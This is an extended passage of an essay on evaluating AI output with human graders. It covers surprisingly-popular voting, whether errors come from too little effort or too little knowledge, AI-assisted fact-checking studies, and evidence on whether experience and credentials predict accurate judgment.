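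Predictions about other people's answers may also reveal who the experts are. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) studies how to do this when nobody has a track record. *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (Wilkening, Martinie and Howe, 2022) uses such predictions to draw on the experts' knowledge in a combined forecast. Prelec told MIT News that "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention". But a crank may also expect to be in the minority, so one person's prediction is weak evidence of expertise.

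Ranking several answers is harder, because even four can go in 24 orders and few people could predict how often others will choose each order. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Shah and colleagues, 2021) used easier questions, such as which option most people would put first, and then compared the options two at a time. The method was tested on 720 online workers, who ranked countries by population, movies by earnings and paintings by price. Adding even a little prediction information gave better results than standard voting rules. The results suggest that asking for a more detailed prediction may be more useful than asking for a more detailed vote, if evaluators have to choose. The procedure needed some questions with known answers to set two parameters.

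All these methods are open to manipulation. A grader who wants an AI system to pass could falsely predict that few others will pass it, which makes the passing votes look surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people in a way that rewards honest answers and accurate predictions. In *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, Schoenebeck and Tao (2021) designed a version for people who care about the outcome, such as professors voting on whether to hire a colleague. In their model, no group of voters can get a better result by lying, but everyone has to know how many voters have already made up their minds.

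### AI models as voters

Classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, have no beliefs about other classifiers, so applying the method to them requires another source of predictions. In *Machine Truth Serum*, Luo and Liu (2019) trained a second model for each classifier to predict how many of the others would agree with it on a given item. They reported better results than majority voting on 12 data sets.

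Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, studied language models and reached a less favorable conclusion about the surprisingly popular method. They calculated the predictions from how often the models' answers matched across many questions, rather than asking the models to predict one another's answers. In a simulation with four voters who were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the method chose correctly between two options 79.9% of the time, compared with 85.1% for a majority vote. Ai and colleagues suggest that language models are accurate enough to leave little systematic bias for the method to correct.

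Their setup may explain the result better. The main analysis assumes that every model does at least as well as chance and that the models err independently given the correct answer, which rules out the kind of shared mistake that Kohli found in AI judges. The predictions are also averages over many questions, so they can't show that a particular question is a trap, which is the information that people who knew about Harrisburg supplied.

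Ai and colleagues also tried an inverse version, which calculates the predictions as if each model had given a different answer. When four models judged which of two AI responses was better, this version was right 73.3% of the time and the majority 72.2%. On exam questions where at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option, the majority was right 17% of the time and the inverse version 19%. Weighting the models by their estimated accuracy raised that to 25%, so most of the shared mistakes remained. An evaluator could instead ask each AI judge to predict the others' verdicts on the same item, which would be closer to the original method.

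### A flawed step in a proof

Suppose 20 graders check an AI-written proof that contains a false step. Six of them (30%) spot it and mark the proof flawed, while the other 14 mark it sound. The six realize that the error is easy to miss and predict that 19% of graders will mark the proof flawed. The 14 see nothing wrong and predict 9%. The average prediction is 0.3 × 19% + 0.7 × 9% = 12%. Since the actual share was 30%, higher than predicted, "flawed" is the surprisingly popular verdict, although it lost the vote by 14 to 6.

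More generally, suppose a share s of the graders object. If they predict that a share a of all graders will object and the rest predict a share b, the objectors win when

s > s × a + (1 − s) × b

The outcome therefore depends on what both sides expect, and small changes in the example can produce the wrong verdict.

| Situation | Graders who object | Average prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
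| The six know that the flaw is easy to miss | 30% | 12% | Flawed (right) |
| The six think the flaw is obvious and predict 80% | 30% | 30.3% | Sound (wrong) |
| The other 14 have no idea what to expect and predict 50% | 30% | 40.7% | Sound (wrong) |
| Nobody spots the flaw | 0% | 5% | Sound (wrong) |
| The proof is correct, but unusual notation confuses three graders | 15% | 12% | Flawed (wrong) |

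The second case is a danger with specialists. Someone who has worked in a field for years may forget that an error isn't obvious to everyone, and the method depends on that person being aware of what the other graders don't know. Evaluators could reduce the risk by telling graders who else is on the panel and how often similar panels have objected to proofs.

In the last case, the gap of three percentage points is smaller than one vote in a panel of 20. An evaluator could require a larger gap before overruling the majority, but would then miss some correct minorities. The problem is worse in small panels. If only one grader in nine knows the answer, that grader casts 11% of the votes, and the method fails if graders predict, on average, that 12% will object.

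When the answer is a proof, the evaluator may not need graders' predictions, because one demonstrable objection can trigger a check. Predictions are more useful when a grader can't easily demonstrate that an answer is wrong, as when an experienced lawyer thinks a strategy will fail. Prelec and colleagues think the method has an advantage over prediction markets because it can handle questions in law, history and public policy that no later event will settle.

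## Whether errors come from too little effort or too little knowledge

A voting rule can only use what at least one grader has noticed. In the example of the flawed proof, 14 of the 20 graders missed the false step. Some of them might have caught it by reading more slowly. Such an error is effort-limited, meaning the grader would have avoided it with more time, care or checking. Others could have read the step ten times without seeing why it was false. Their error is knowledge-limited, meaning they lacked the specialist knowledge to avoid it, even with unlimited time and care.

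Whether errors come from too little effort or too little knowledge affects how an evaluator should spend a grading budget. Suppose the evaluator can pay for nine hours of grading on each AI answer. Also suppose that graders who spend an hour each are right 60% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that the majority decides.

| | Nine graders, one hour each | Three graders, three hours each |
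|---|---|---|
| Extra time raises each grader's accuracy to 80% | 73% | 90% |
| Extra time makes no difference | 73% | 65% |

If graders make errors only because they hurry, three careful graders are better than nine hasty ones. But extra time doesn't help graders who lack the necessary knowledge. If most of them would approve a wrong dose however long they looked at it, only someone who knows the correct dose can help.

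Adding graders fixes effort-limited errors only if different graders miss different things. If each of nine graders skims a different part of an AI-written report, together they probably cover all of it. If all nine skip the references because nobody asked them to check, a hundred would skip them too. The radiologists who overlooked the gorilla in a lung scan knew what a gorilla looks like, but they were searching for nodules. When graders share effort-limited errors like these, fixing them requires different instructions rather than more graders.

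The boundary also depends on how long the evaluator can wait. A mathematician from another field could learn the missing theory in a year or two. In practice, an error counts as knowledge-limited if the grader couldn't correct it in the time the evaluator can pay for.

### Telling them apart

An evaluator who has some items with known answers can test the graders.

| Test | If effort is lacking | If knowledge is lacking |
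|---|---|---|
| Give the same grader more time, a search tool or a warning | Accuracy rises | Accuracy barely changes |
| Have the grader judge the item again later, without seeing the first verdict | The grader often corrects the error | The grader repeats the error or guesses |
| Point out the fault | The grader can confirm it | The grader can't tell whether it is a real fault |

These tests can mislead because a warning makes graders more suspicious, but not necessarily more accurate. Suppose a grader sees 100 faulty answers and 100 sound ones, and rejects 40 of the faulty ones and 10 of the sound ones. After a warning, the grader rejects 60 faulty answers and 30 sound ones. The grader now catches 20 more faulty answers but also rejects 20 more sound ones, so the number judged correctly is still 130 out of 200.

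Graders who are guessing also change their verdicts on a second look, so a changed verdict isn't always a sign of haste. The share of wrong first verdicts that a second look corrects is a more useful measure. When there are two options, a guesser corrects half of them, and a capable but hasty grader should correct more.

When a grader misses a fault, the evaluator can point it out to learn whether the grader failed to find it or doesn't understand it. It took a specialist to find the gap in First Proof's surface-smoothing proof, for example, but a non-specialist could confirm it. For faults like that, the panel can leave confirmation to others. The evaluator should also include a few false objections, since an agreeable grader might confirm anything.

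Planted errors are easier to interpret when the evaluator controls what graders need to catch them. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an experiment in which 12 experts were told to verify an AI's scores for teaching videos, not copy them. Some of the scores were deliberately wrong. The researchers left out errors that required knowledge from outside the video, so an expert who missed an error could have caught it by paying closer attention to the video.

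### Science questions that a web search did not solve

GPQA is the best-known case of errors that more time didn't fix. David Rein and colleagues released this set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry in 2023. Specialists wrote the questions to be hard to answer with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the original results. Skilled non-experts, with unrestricted web access and over 30 minutes per question on average, got 34% right, while guessing would get 25%. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65%.

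The searching achieved little, by a rough estimate. If people know or find the answer to a share k of the questions and guess on the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. Under this model, the non-experts solved 12% of the questions and the specialists 53%. The specialists' result reflects the fact that a doctorate in chemistry doesn't make someone a specialist in every chemistry question.

The non-experts in GPQA had to find an answer, while a grader judges one that is already given. Someone who can't work out which compound a reaction produces may still be able to follow a good explanation of it. GPQA may therefore understate how well non-experts would grade answers that come with explanations, or overstate it if wrong answers also come with convincing explanations.

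GPQA is no longer a useful test of AI models. Most developers report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers had answered correctly and most non-experts had got wrong. Because the questions were selected for this gap, the human scores for the full set don't apply to the subset. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* calls GPQA "clearly saturated", and according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), the company no longer runs it on new models. A non-expert given these questions today could ask a model, but would then have to decide whether to believe its answer.

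### Experts who had not been told to look

Specialists also make errors from too little effort. In a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, experts rated research proposals written by an AI system as more novel than those written by people. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told 13 experts to presume that an AI-written document was plagiarized and to search for its source.

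The experts examined 50 documents. Thirty-six were new proposals on topics the experts had named as their specialties, four came from Si's study, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, an automated research system. A score of 5 meant the method matched one or two earlier papers point for point, and a 4 meant it borrowed heavily from two or three without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the supposed sources' authors. After the replies, 12 of the 50 documents (24%) still had a score of 4 or 5. Including cases where they couldn't reach the source authors brought the figure to 36%.

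One confirmed case was a proposal from Si's study whose "resonance graph" was the "weighted adjacency matrix" of a 2023 paper under a new name. The rest of its method also matched that paper. The study's reviewers, who were rating novelty and feasibility, had not noticed.

The new instruction also produced false alarms. The source authors responded about 18 documents that the experts had scored 4 or 5, and six of those scores then fell to 3 or lower. Authors may also be quick to see their own work in someone else's. Giving comparable experts the same documents under both instructions would have been a cleaner test. Still, 12 confirmed cases in 50 documents is a lot for a kind of fault that the earlier reviewers had not reported, and the main change was what the experts were looking for.

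Gupta and Pruthi also separated finding from understanding, but with AI models instead of people. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then tested whether two models could detect the copying.

| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| An academic search engine | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Only its memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

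Both models usually recognized a copy when they were shown the original, but they often failed to find the original themselves. GPT-4o probably did better from memory because it had written the copies. Both models are now old, and every proposal in the set was a copy, so the test couldn't measure how often they would wrongly flag original work. On a smaller sample of 36 copies, the plagiarism checker Turnitin and the academic search tool OpenScholar found none of the sources. A panel that has to detect copied research may therefore need better searching more than better judgment.

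### Raters who hardly read

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared crowd workers with three English teachers. Both groups rated short stories by Reddit users and by GPT-2, an early language model whose stories often wandered off the subject. They scored grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability from 1 to 5. Workers who saw only GPT-2's stories gave scores similar to those from workers who saw only human stories.

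Many workers can't have read the stories properly. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story and its four scores. One worker's recorded time averaged six minutes, but the actual median was 13 seconds. When Karpinska and colleagues removed the hurried workers from one day's data, the average coherence score for the human stories rose from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38.

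Haste was only part of the problem. Another group of workers, who rated a human story and a GPT-2 story side by side, did notice the difference. The table shows how much higher the average score was for human stories than for GPT-2's.

| Raters | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who saw one kind of story | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.27 |
| Workers who saw both side by side | 0.44 | 0.79 |
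| Teachers | 0.65 | 1.28 |

The workers could evidently tell a coherent story from an incoherent one but lacked a standard of comparison. The teachers had one because the same three rated the human stories and, a week later, GPT-2's. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale, while most workers rated only one or two. Part of the teachers' advantage therefore came from how the study assigned the stories. The teachers cost only a little more, at $187.50 for 200 stories compared with $144 for the workers.

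Even the teachers made mistakes. Two of them met to discuss the 60 stories they had disagreed on most, and first rated them again without seeing their earlier scores. In about 20% of cases, one of them contradicted their own earlier rating, which Karpinska and colleagues attributed to honest lapses. The rate across all the stories was probably lower, since these were the most disputed. Other disagreements arose because a teacher lacked some general knowledge that the story relied on, which rereading would not have supplied. The two also disagreed on whether slang counts as bad grammar. They settled 80% of the cases through discussion.

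### What searching adds

The lay fact-checkers in the study by Resnick and colleagues received no training in research. Requiring them to search for evidence raised the correlation between one rater's ratings and one journalist's from 0.46 to 0.52, although some of the gain may be due to which raters stayed in the search group.

Searching also reduced the errors that raters shared. By the variance formula, the average rating of an unlimited panel would have a correlation of about 0.71 with a journalist's rating if the panel only read the articles, and 0.76 if it searched. Liberals and conservatives also agreed more closely. The correlation between their average ratings was 0.82 when they only read, 0.88 when they searched and 0.90 when they reviewed links that others had found.

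Searching well is partly a habit that people can learn. Resnick and colleagues cite research by Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, in which journalists checked an unfamiliar article by looking up what other sources said. College students and even history professors relied more on the article itself. In a later study, two 75-minute lessons improved students' searches. If non-specialists fail at a task, an evaluator might therefore try training them for an afternoon before concluding that the task needs a specialist.

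### Training that barely improved accuracy

Brief training doesn't always work. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 crowd workers whether short stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a machine. The workers were right 58% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 50% of the time, no better than chance, when it was GPT-3. They mostly cited spelling, grammar and style, which GPT-3 handled well, and different workers used the same feature to reach opposite conclusions.

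Clark and colleagues then gave new workers one of three short trainings. Accuracy was 52% after written advice on what to look for, 55% after three practice rounds with explained answers, and 53% after comparing pairs of passages. Only the practice rounds were significantly better than no training, though not within any single kind of text. They also doubled the share of workers' reasons that concerned content, from 25% to 50%, but this more sensible focus barely improved accuracy.

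Three examples may have been too few, and the workers may have needed much more experience of machine-written text. Alternatively, a hundred words of GPT-3's writing may contain too little evidence for anyone to judge, in which case neither effort nor knowledge would help. A group of specialists judging the same passages could have shown which explanation was right, but the study didn't include one. Pooling the workers' judgments might have improved accuracy more than training did. If trained workers were right 55% of the time on every passage and erred independently, the majority vote of 25 workers would be right about 69% of the time.

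### AI help with the evidence

If a model can supply the facts a grader is missing, more effort could prevent some errors that came from too little knowledge, and careful people without specialist training could judge harder material. In a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested AI help with fact-checking. People recruited online judged whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. For each sentence, an AI assistant had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of that work.

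The main comparison covered the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. When its verdict was right, showing people only the search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When its verdict was wrong, the same material did not lower it (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the assistant was right, but made people significantly less accurate than people without help when it was wrong. Only the version with search results and quotations alone significantly improved overall accuracy.

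Combining people with the AI assistant worked better than using either alone. The assistant alone judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the assistant's verdict was used wherever it was confident and the rest were decided by a majority vote among people who had search results and quotations.

The benefit of assistance didn't last. In a later round with the same pool of people, individual accuracy without help was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, though weaker raters may also have dropped out. The quotations no longer helped on the uncertain sentences, and the assistant's full output, with its verdict and confidence level, made people less accurate than they were on their own.

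### Fluent wrong answers

Checking a sentence against a web page takes little specialist knowledge. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used harder material, with two-option questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and the invented language Lojban. In one experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning for each of 48 questions and knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. They then researched each question online for about 20 minutes without using AI.

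The freelancers who received no further help were right on 74% of the questions; they would have scored 75% by accepting all of GPT-4's answers. Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when the answers were wrong, apparently because they took support for any part of an answer as support for its conclusion. A bonus of $15 for each correct answer didn't prevent this. The other half of the freelancers also received AI-written suggestions of what to investigate, and they scored 73%. Specialists thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to be useful.

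Another ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answers held the 106 back. But the two high scores suggest that a non-specialist with a browser could find most of the answers, which means many of the other people's errors were probably not due to a lack of knowledge.

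Seeing the same AI answer may also make graders' mistakes more alike. The standard deviation of people's scores was 12 percentage points among the ten who worked alone, and 4 among those who saw GPT-4's answers without the suggestions. If each person had independently had a 74% chance of getting each of the 48 questions right, luck would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points. The lower figure of 4 suggests that they tended to get the same questions right and wrong, as they would if most of them followed GPT-4. If so, pooling their votes would have added little.

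*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a similar narrowing in a demonstration with a single conference paper. The original reviewers rated the paper 3, 6, 6 and 8, while four people who worked from the same AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The second group agreed more closely, but nothing shows that their ratings were more accurate.

Arguments for both sides may offer some protection when the AI is wrong. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 about four problems each. Those who first read the model's case for each of the two answers did better when its preferred answer was wrong, though not overall. Jain and colleagues showed people two opposing cases, which neither helped nor harmed them, possibly because they ignored both. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested a fuller debate, with three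 rounds in which the human judge could question both sides, and its results favored debate. But it compared debate with a single AI adviser that had to defend an assigned position, true or false, which is easier to outperform than an adviser that gives its own, usually correct answer.

An earlier result was more encouraging. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that people did worse on factual questions when the conversation went beyond one exchange, though harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. People may have succeeded by answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. If so, the advantage will shrink as models come to know everything the graders know.

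None of these experiments gave specialists and non-specialists the same wrong AI answers, so they don't show that fluent errors mislead less qualified graders more. In Recchia's experiment with freelancers, those who reported medical or legal experience did not do significantly better than the others. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that AI judges that can interpret both images and text can also be misled.

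AI help can also make a grader's judgment look more expert than it is. In *Diptych* (2026), people compared pieces of music with an AI tool's help and afterwards wrote longer comments with more technical terms, but expert support for their judgments did not rise to match. An evaluator who chose graders by how knowledgeable their comments sound could easily pick the wrong ones.

Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's advice if they had to decide before seeing it. Recchia's freelancers recorded a first opinion before they saw GPT-4's answer, but they still became more confident in its mistakes. People who have only made a quick guess may still be persuaded by a well-written explanation. Graders might do better if they finished their own research before seeing the AI's reasoning, but neither experiment tested that order.

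## Whether experience and credentials predict accurate judgment

Evaluators who need graders with enough knowledge to judge an AI system's answers usually look for them by their credentials. For *ChatGPT for diabetes education*, researchers recruited five board-certified endocrinologists, each with at least ten years' experience of managing diabetes, to rate ten of ChatGPT-4o's answers. Courts choose experts in much the same way. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* examines 11 experts in one Australian case, and the record had information about tested ability for only three of them. One of the three, a bloodstain analyst, classified stains while testifying and then conceded that some earlier classifications in the case were wrong.

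The case for relying on a few specialists assumes that an evaluator can pick out good judges by their experience and credentials. Whether that works depends on what the judges assess and how they learned to assess it.

### When practice produces skill

Researchers who studied physicists tended to find impressive skill, while those who studied clinical psychologists found little. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) attributes this difference to the experts' tasks. Experts tend to do well when they judge things rather than people's behavior, when those things don't change during the judgment, and when similar problems recur. It also helps if they can break a problem into parts, use decision aids and find out whether they were right.

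Shanteau listed astronomers, livestock judges, accountants and mathematicians among the skilled judges, and stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers and personnel selectors among the poor ones. Physicians, nurses and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their work and not others.

Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The two had expected to disagree, since Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment and Gary Klein had studied the successes of firefighters and nurses. The first condition is a regular environment, meaning that what the expert can observe is reliably connected to what is true or will happen. The second is long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Misleading feedback can be worse than none, as in the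 paper's story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he infected them and confirmed his own predictions.

These conditions apply to quick, intuitive judgments and matter less when a grader checks a calculation line by line. But specialists often use intuition to decide where to look, as Abouzaid did when he knew an AI's proof had a gap before he found it.

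| | Weather forecasting | Psychotherapy | Grading AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the environment regular? | Yes for temperature and rain, less so for hail | Only partly | Yes for proofs and code, much less for a paper's importance |
| Is feedback prompt and clear? | Yes, usually within days | During a session, but rarely on long-term predictions | Within minutes for a bug, after years for a paper's influence |
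| Do similar problems recur? | Daily | Patients differ | Routine checks recur, but new ideas differ |

Weather forecasters meet both conditions. According to *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997), their temperature and rain forecasts were highly accurate, and different forecasters agreed closely. Accuracy varied much more between tasks than between forecasters, so the task an evaluator sets may matter more than the experts they hire.

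Kahneman and Klein argue that good feedback on short-term judgments can make professionals overconfident about long-term ones. A therapist can see at once that a remark has upset a client, but may never learn whether a prediction about the client's next five years was right. Kahneman and Klein call skill at some of a profession's tasks but not others "fractionated expertise", and consider it typical.

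People who grade AI research are probably better at some judgments than others. A researcher who has run hundreds of experiments has had plenty of feedback on which bugs ruin a result, but may have had almost none on which papers turn out to matter. Someone who rejects a paper, for example, rarely learns what would have come of it. An evaluator could therefore trust one specialist's verdict on an AI-written paper's code and still want several opinions on its importance.

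### Years of experience

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White et al., 2009) combined 75 studies of how 4,607 clinicians' experience related to the accuracy of their judgments about mental health and other psychological matters. Clinicians with more education or clinical experience were more accurate on average, but only by 0.12 standard deviations (d = 0.12). If accuracy follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen clinician from the more experienced group would be more accurate than one from the less experienced group about 53% of the time.

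Doctors with more experience often performed worse. *Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) covers 62 evaluations of how doctors' knowledge or quality of care varied with their age or years in practice.

| Result with more years in practice | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Worse on every outcome | 32 (52%) |
| Worse on some outcomes, no difference on others | 13 (21%) |
| No difference | 13 (21%) |
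| Better at first, then worse | 2 (3%) |
| Better on some outcomes, no difference on others | 1 (2%) |
| Better on every outcome | 1 (2%) |

This count doesn't measure how much worse the older doctors were. One of the strongest studies in the review followed 39,007 patients hospitalized with heart attacks. Mortality rose by 0.5% for every year since the doctor had graduated, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

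All 12 evaluations of what doctors knew found that older doctors knew less, probably because medical knowledge goes out of date. In a survey of 1,211 doctors about heart attacks, those under 40 were more likely to know which treatments save lives and which ones trials had discredited. Specialists in that survey also knew more than generalists, so specializing helped even though years in practice didn't. AI research changes faster than cardiology, so requiring graders to have ten years' experience may exclude people who learned the current methods.

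The best-known evidence against experts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. In Kahneman and Klein's summary, highly educated and experienced experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) gives some of the correlations. Experts in greater demand with governments, businesses and the media were more overconfident (0.33). Experts' ratings of the relevance of their own expertise had almost no correlation with their calibration (0.09).

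Kahneman and Klein attribute the poor forecasts in Tetlock's study to the task, because they think nobody can predict large political changes years ahead. If they are right, Tetlock's result is weak evidence about how well specialists check proofs, but it is a reason for caution when asking them which AI-written research plan will succeed over ten years.

### Reputation and academic rank

In their workshops, Burgman and colleagues tested whether experts can recognize the good judges among themselves. Participants' ratings of their own expertise correlated 0.68 to 0.94 with their colleagues' ratings of them. They evidently agreed on what an expert looks like, even though in some workshops most participants hardly knew one another and had heard only a short introduction from each person.

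Across the six workshops, the correlation between a person's standing and the accuracy of their final answers ranged from −0.12 to 0.47, where a positive figure means that better-regarded people were closer to the truth. None of the correlations was statistically significant, which takes about 0.44 in a group of 20. Their average, weighted by group size, is about 0.18, but such short tests pull any correlation towards zero. Reputation therefore probably does predict accuracy, but only weakly.

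After discussion, the group's average answer was about as accurate as the initial answers of its best-regarded member, or more accurate, except in one workshop where that member was slightly more accurate.

In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope compared academics with non-experts on a task closer to research, predicting the results of an experiment. They had people do tedious work under 15 different incentives, some of them financial. They asked 208 academic experts, as well as doctoral students, undergraduates, business students and an online sample, to predict how each incentive would work. Among the academics, accuracy was unrelated to citations, academic rank, field or experience with similar experiments. The academics' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts.

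The academics as a group predicted the size of the results better than the non-experts did, but were no better at ranking the incentives from least to most effective. If this carries over to AI output, an evaluator might need experts to decide how good an answer is, but less qualified graders could decide which of two answers is better.

DellaVigna and Pope also found that effort, confidence and measured ability predicted accuracy to some extent, especially among non-experts. They used these measures to select a group of non-experts who then outperformed the academics on forecasts not used in the selection.

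### What credentials do show

Defenders of credentials reply that most of these correlations come from comparing people who are already qualified. One of Spengler's 75 studies, by Lambert and Wertheimer (1988), instead compared people who had no clinical experience with people who had a lot. It found an effect of 1.71, more than 14 times the average across the 75 studies. With an effect that large, an experienced person would be more accurate than an inexperienced one about 89% of the time.

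Other comparisons between fields also favor people trained in the subject. Specialists did far better than skilled non-experts on GPQA. *The Power of Multimodality in Multimodal Large Language Models* describes a 25-question wound-care exam on which a surgeon with ten years of wound-care practice scored 96% and a certified wound-care nurse scored 92%, well above doctors in general internal medicine. Only a few people took the exam, but the ranking is consistent with relevant training improving performance.

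A credential can separate people who know a field from people who don't, and still not show who is best among those who have it. Statisticians call this restriction of range. Suppose eight people apply to grade AI-written tax advice, and a test with known answers measures their accuracy:

| Years of training in tax | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 50% | 62% | 52% | 60% | 71% | 80% | 70% | 79% |

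Training and accuracy have a correlation of 0.91 across all eight graders, but only 0.35 among the four with at least nine years of training. Those four differ little in training, so other differences between them explain more of the variation in their accuracy. Hiring them instead of the other four raises average accuracy from 56% to 75%, but a researcher who studied only those four might conclude that training hardly matters.

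If accuracy rises steadily with a credential, and varies equally around that trend at every level, the correlation r in the whole population shrinks among the people selected to

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the spread of the credential among the selected people divided by its spread in the population. If the correlation is 0.5 in the population, it falls to about 0.23 among the best-credentialed tenth.

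Restriction of range doesn't explain all of the evidence. It can weaken a positive correlation but can't by itself produce a negative one like that in Choudhry's review. Burgman's workshops also covered a wide range, from relative novices to people with decades of experience, and Tetlock compared his experts with people who had no training. An evaluator can reasonably require a credential for work that depends on specialist knowledge, but there is much less support for choosing the most senior applicant over another qualified one.

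### Testing with questions whose answers are known

Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, include superior performance that a person can reproduce in their account of expertise, and an evaluator can observe that directly by giving a test. The risk analyst Roger Cooke published a well-known way to turn such a test into weights in 1991. It is meant for quantities, such as how many patients in 1,000 would suffer a side effect:

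1. Choose test questions whose answers the evaluator knows and the experts don't.
2. For each question, ask every expert for a low, a middle and a high figure. The expert should see a 5% chance that the truth is below the low figure, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 5% chance that it is above the high one.
3. Count where the true answers fall. With 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one below the low figure, nine on each side of the middle figure but within the range, and one above the high figure. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would stray at least this far from that pattern by luck.
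4. Give each expert an information score, which is higher when the ranges are narrower.
5. Multiply the two scores. Drop anyone whose calibration is below a chosen cutoff, and scale the remaining products so that they add up to 100%.
6. Use these weights to average the experts' probabilities on the real questions.

In this example the information scores are made up, but the calibration scores follow from the counts:

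| | True answers below, lower half, upper half, above | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 61% |
| Expert B | 2, 7, 8, 3 | 0.27 | 1.6 | 39% |
| Expert C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.5 | 0% |

The correct answer fell outside Expert C's ranges on ten of the 20 questions, rather than the expected two or so. Yet C gives the most precise answers and would probably make the strongest impression in a meeting.

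Evaluators who need yes-or-no verdicts can use the simpler log-odds weights. Either way, they need questions that resemble the real work. Burgman and colleagues suggest drawing them from unpublished results, earlier cases and data from other places. Experts in their study were also more willing to take part than one might fear, since only one of the 124 participants refused to let the researchers use their estimates.

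A test of knowledge can be a weak measure of judgment. Quizzes helped pick better panels for the surprisingly popular method, but among 515 forecasters from the Good Judgment Project, scores on a political knowledge test correlated only 0.10 with accuracy. Likewise, a pharmacology quiz would be a poorer test for medical graders than having them grade a set of AI answers that includes some wrong doses.

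### Past scores and agreement

The knowledge-test figure comes from Atanasov and Himmelstein, who compared many ways of spotting good forecasters among those 515 people. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves and checked how well measures from one half predicted accuracy on the other. They collected test scores and personal details separately.

| What is known about the forecaster | Strength of correlation with accuracy |
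|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other half of the questions | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the group's combined forecast | 0.60 |
| Revising forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Revising forecasts often | 0.32 |
| Score on reasoning tests | 0.27 |
| Score on political knowledge tests | 0.10 |
| Having an advanced degree | 0.01 |
| Rating oneself an expert on the question | 0.00 |

Past accuracy was the best predictor by a clear margin, which is also why select crowds and superforecasters do well. The 0.74 figure is somewhat high for practical use because both halves came from the same period, and forecasters' ranks were much less stable from one season to the next. The figure for advanced degrees is also affected by restriction of range, since the project had recruited people who already had a bachelor's degree.

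Tetlock's data suggest that accuracy carries over only partly from one subject to another. Experts' calibration inside their specialty correlated at 0.39 with their calibration outside it. A grader who judges AI-written biology well is therefore more likely than an untested person to judge chemistry well, but the evaluator should still test them on chemistry.

Scoring graders by how close their answers are to the group's is useful because it requires no reference answers. Like the Dawid-Skene method, it relies on the group being mostly right, so if only two graders in ten know the correct dose, those two score poorly. In another study that Atanasov and Himmelstein cite, scores of this kind were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than strong ones. An evaluator could use agreement to drop careless graders, then use questions with known answers to find the best of the rest.

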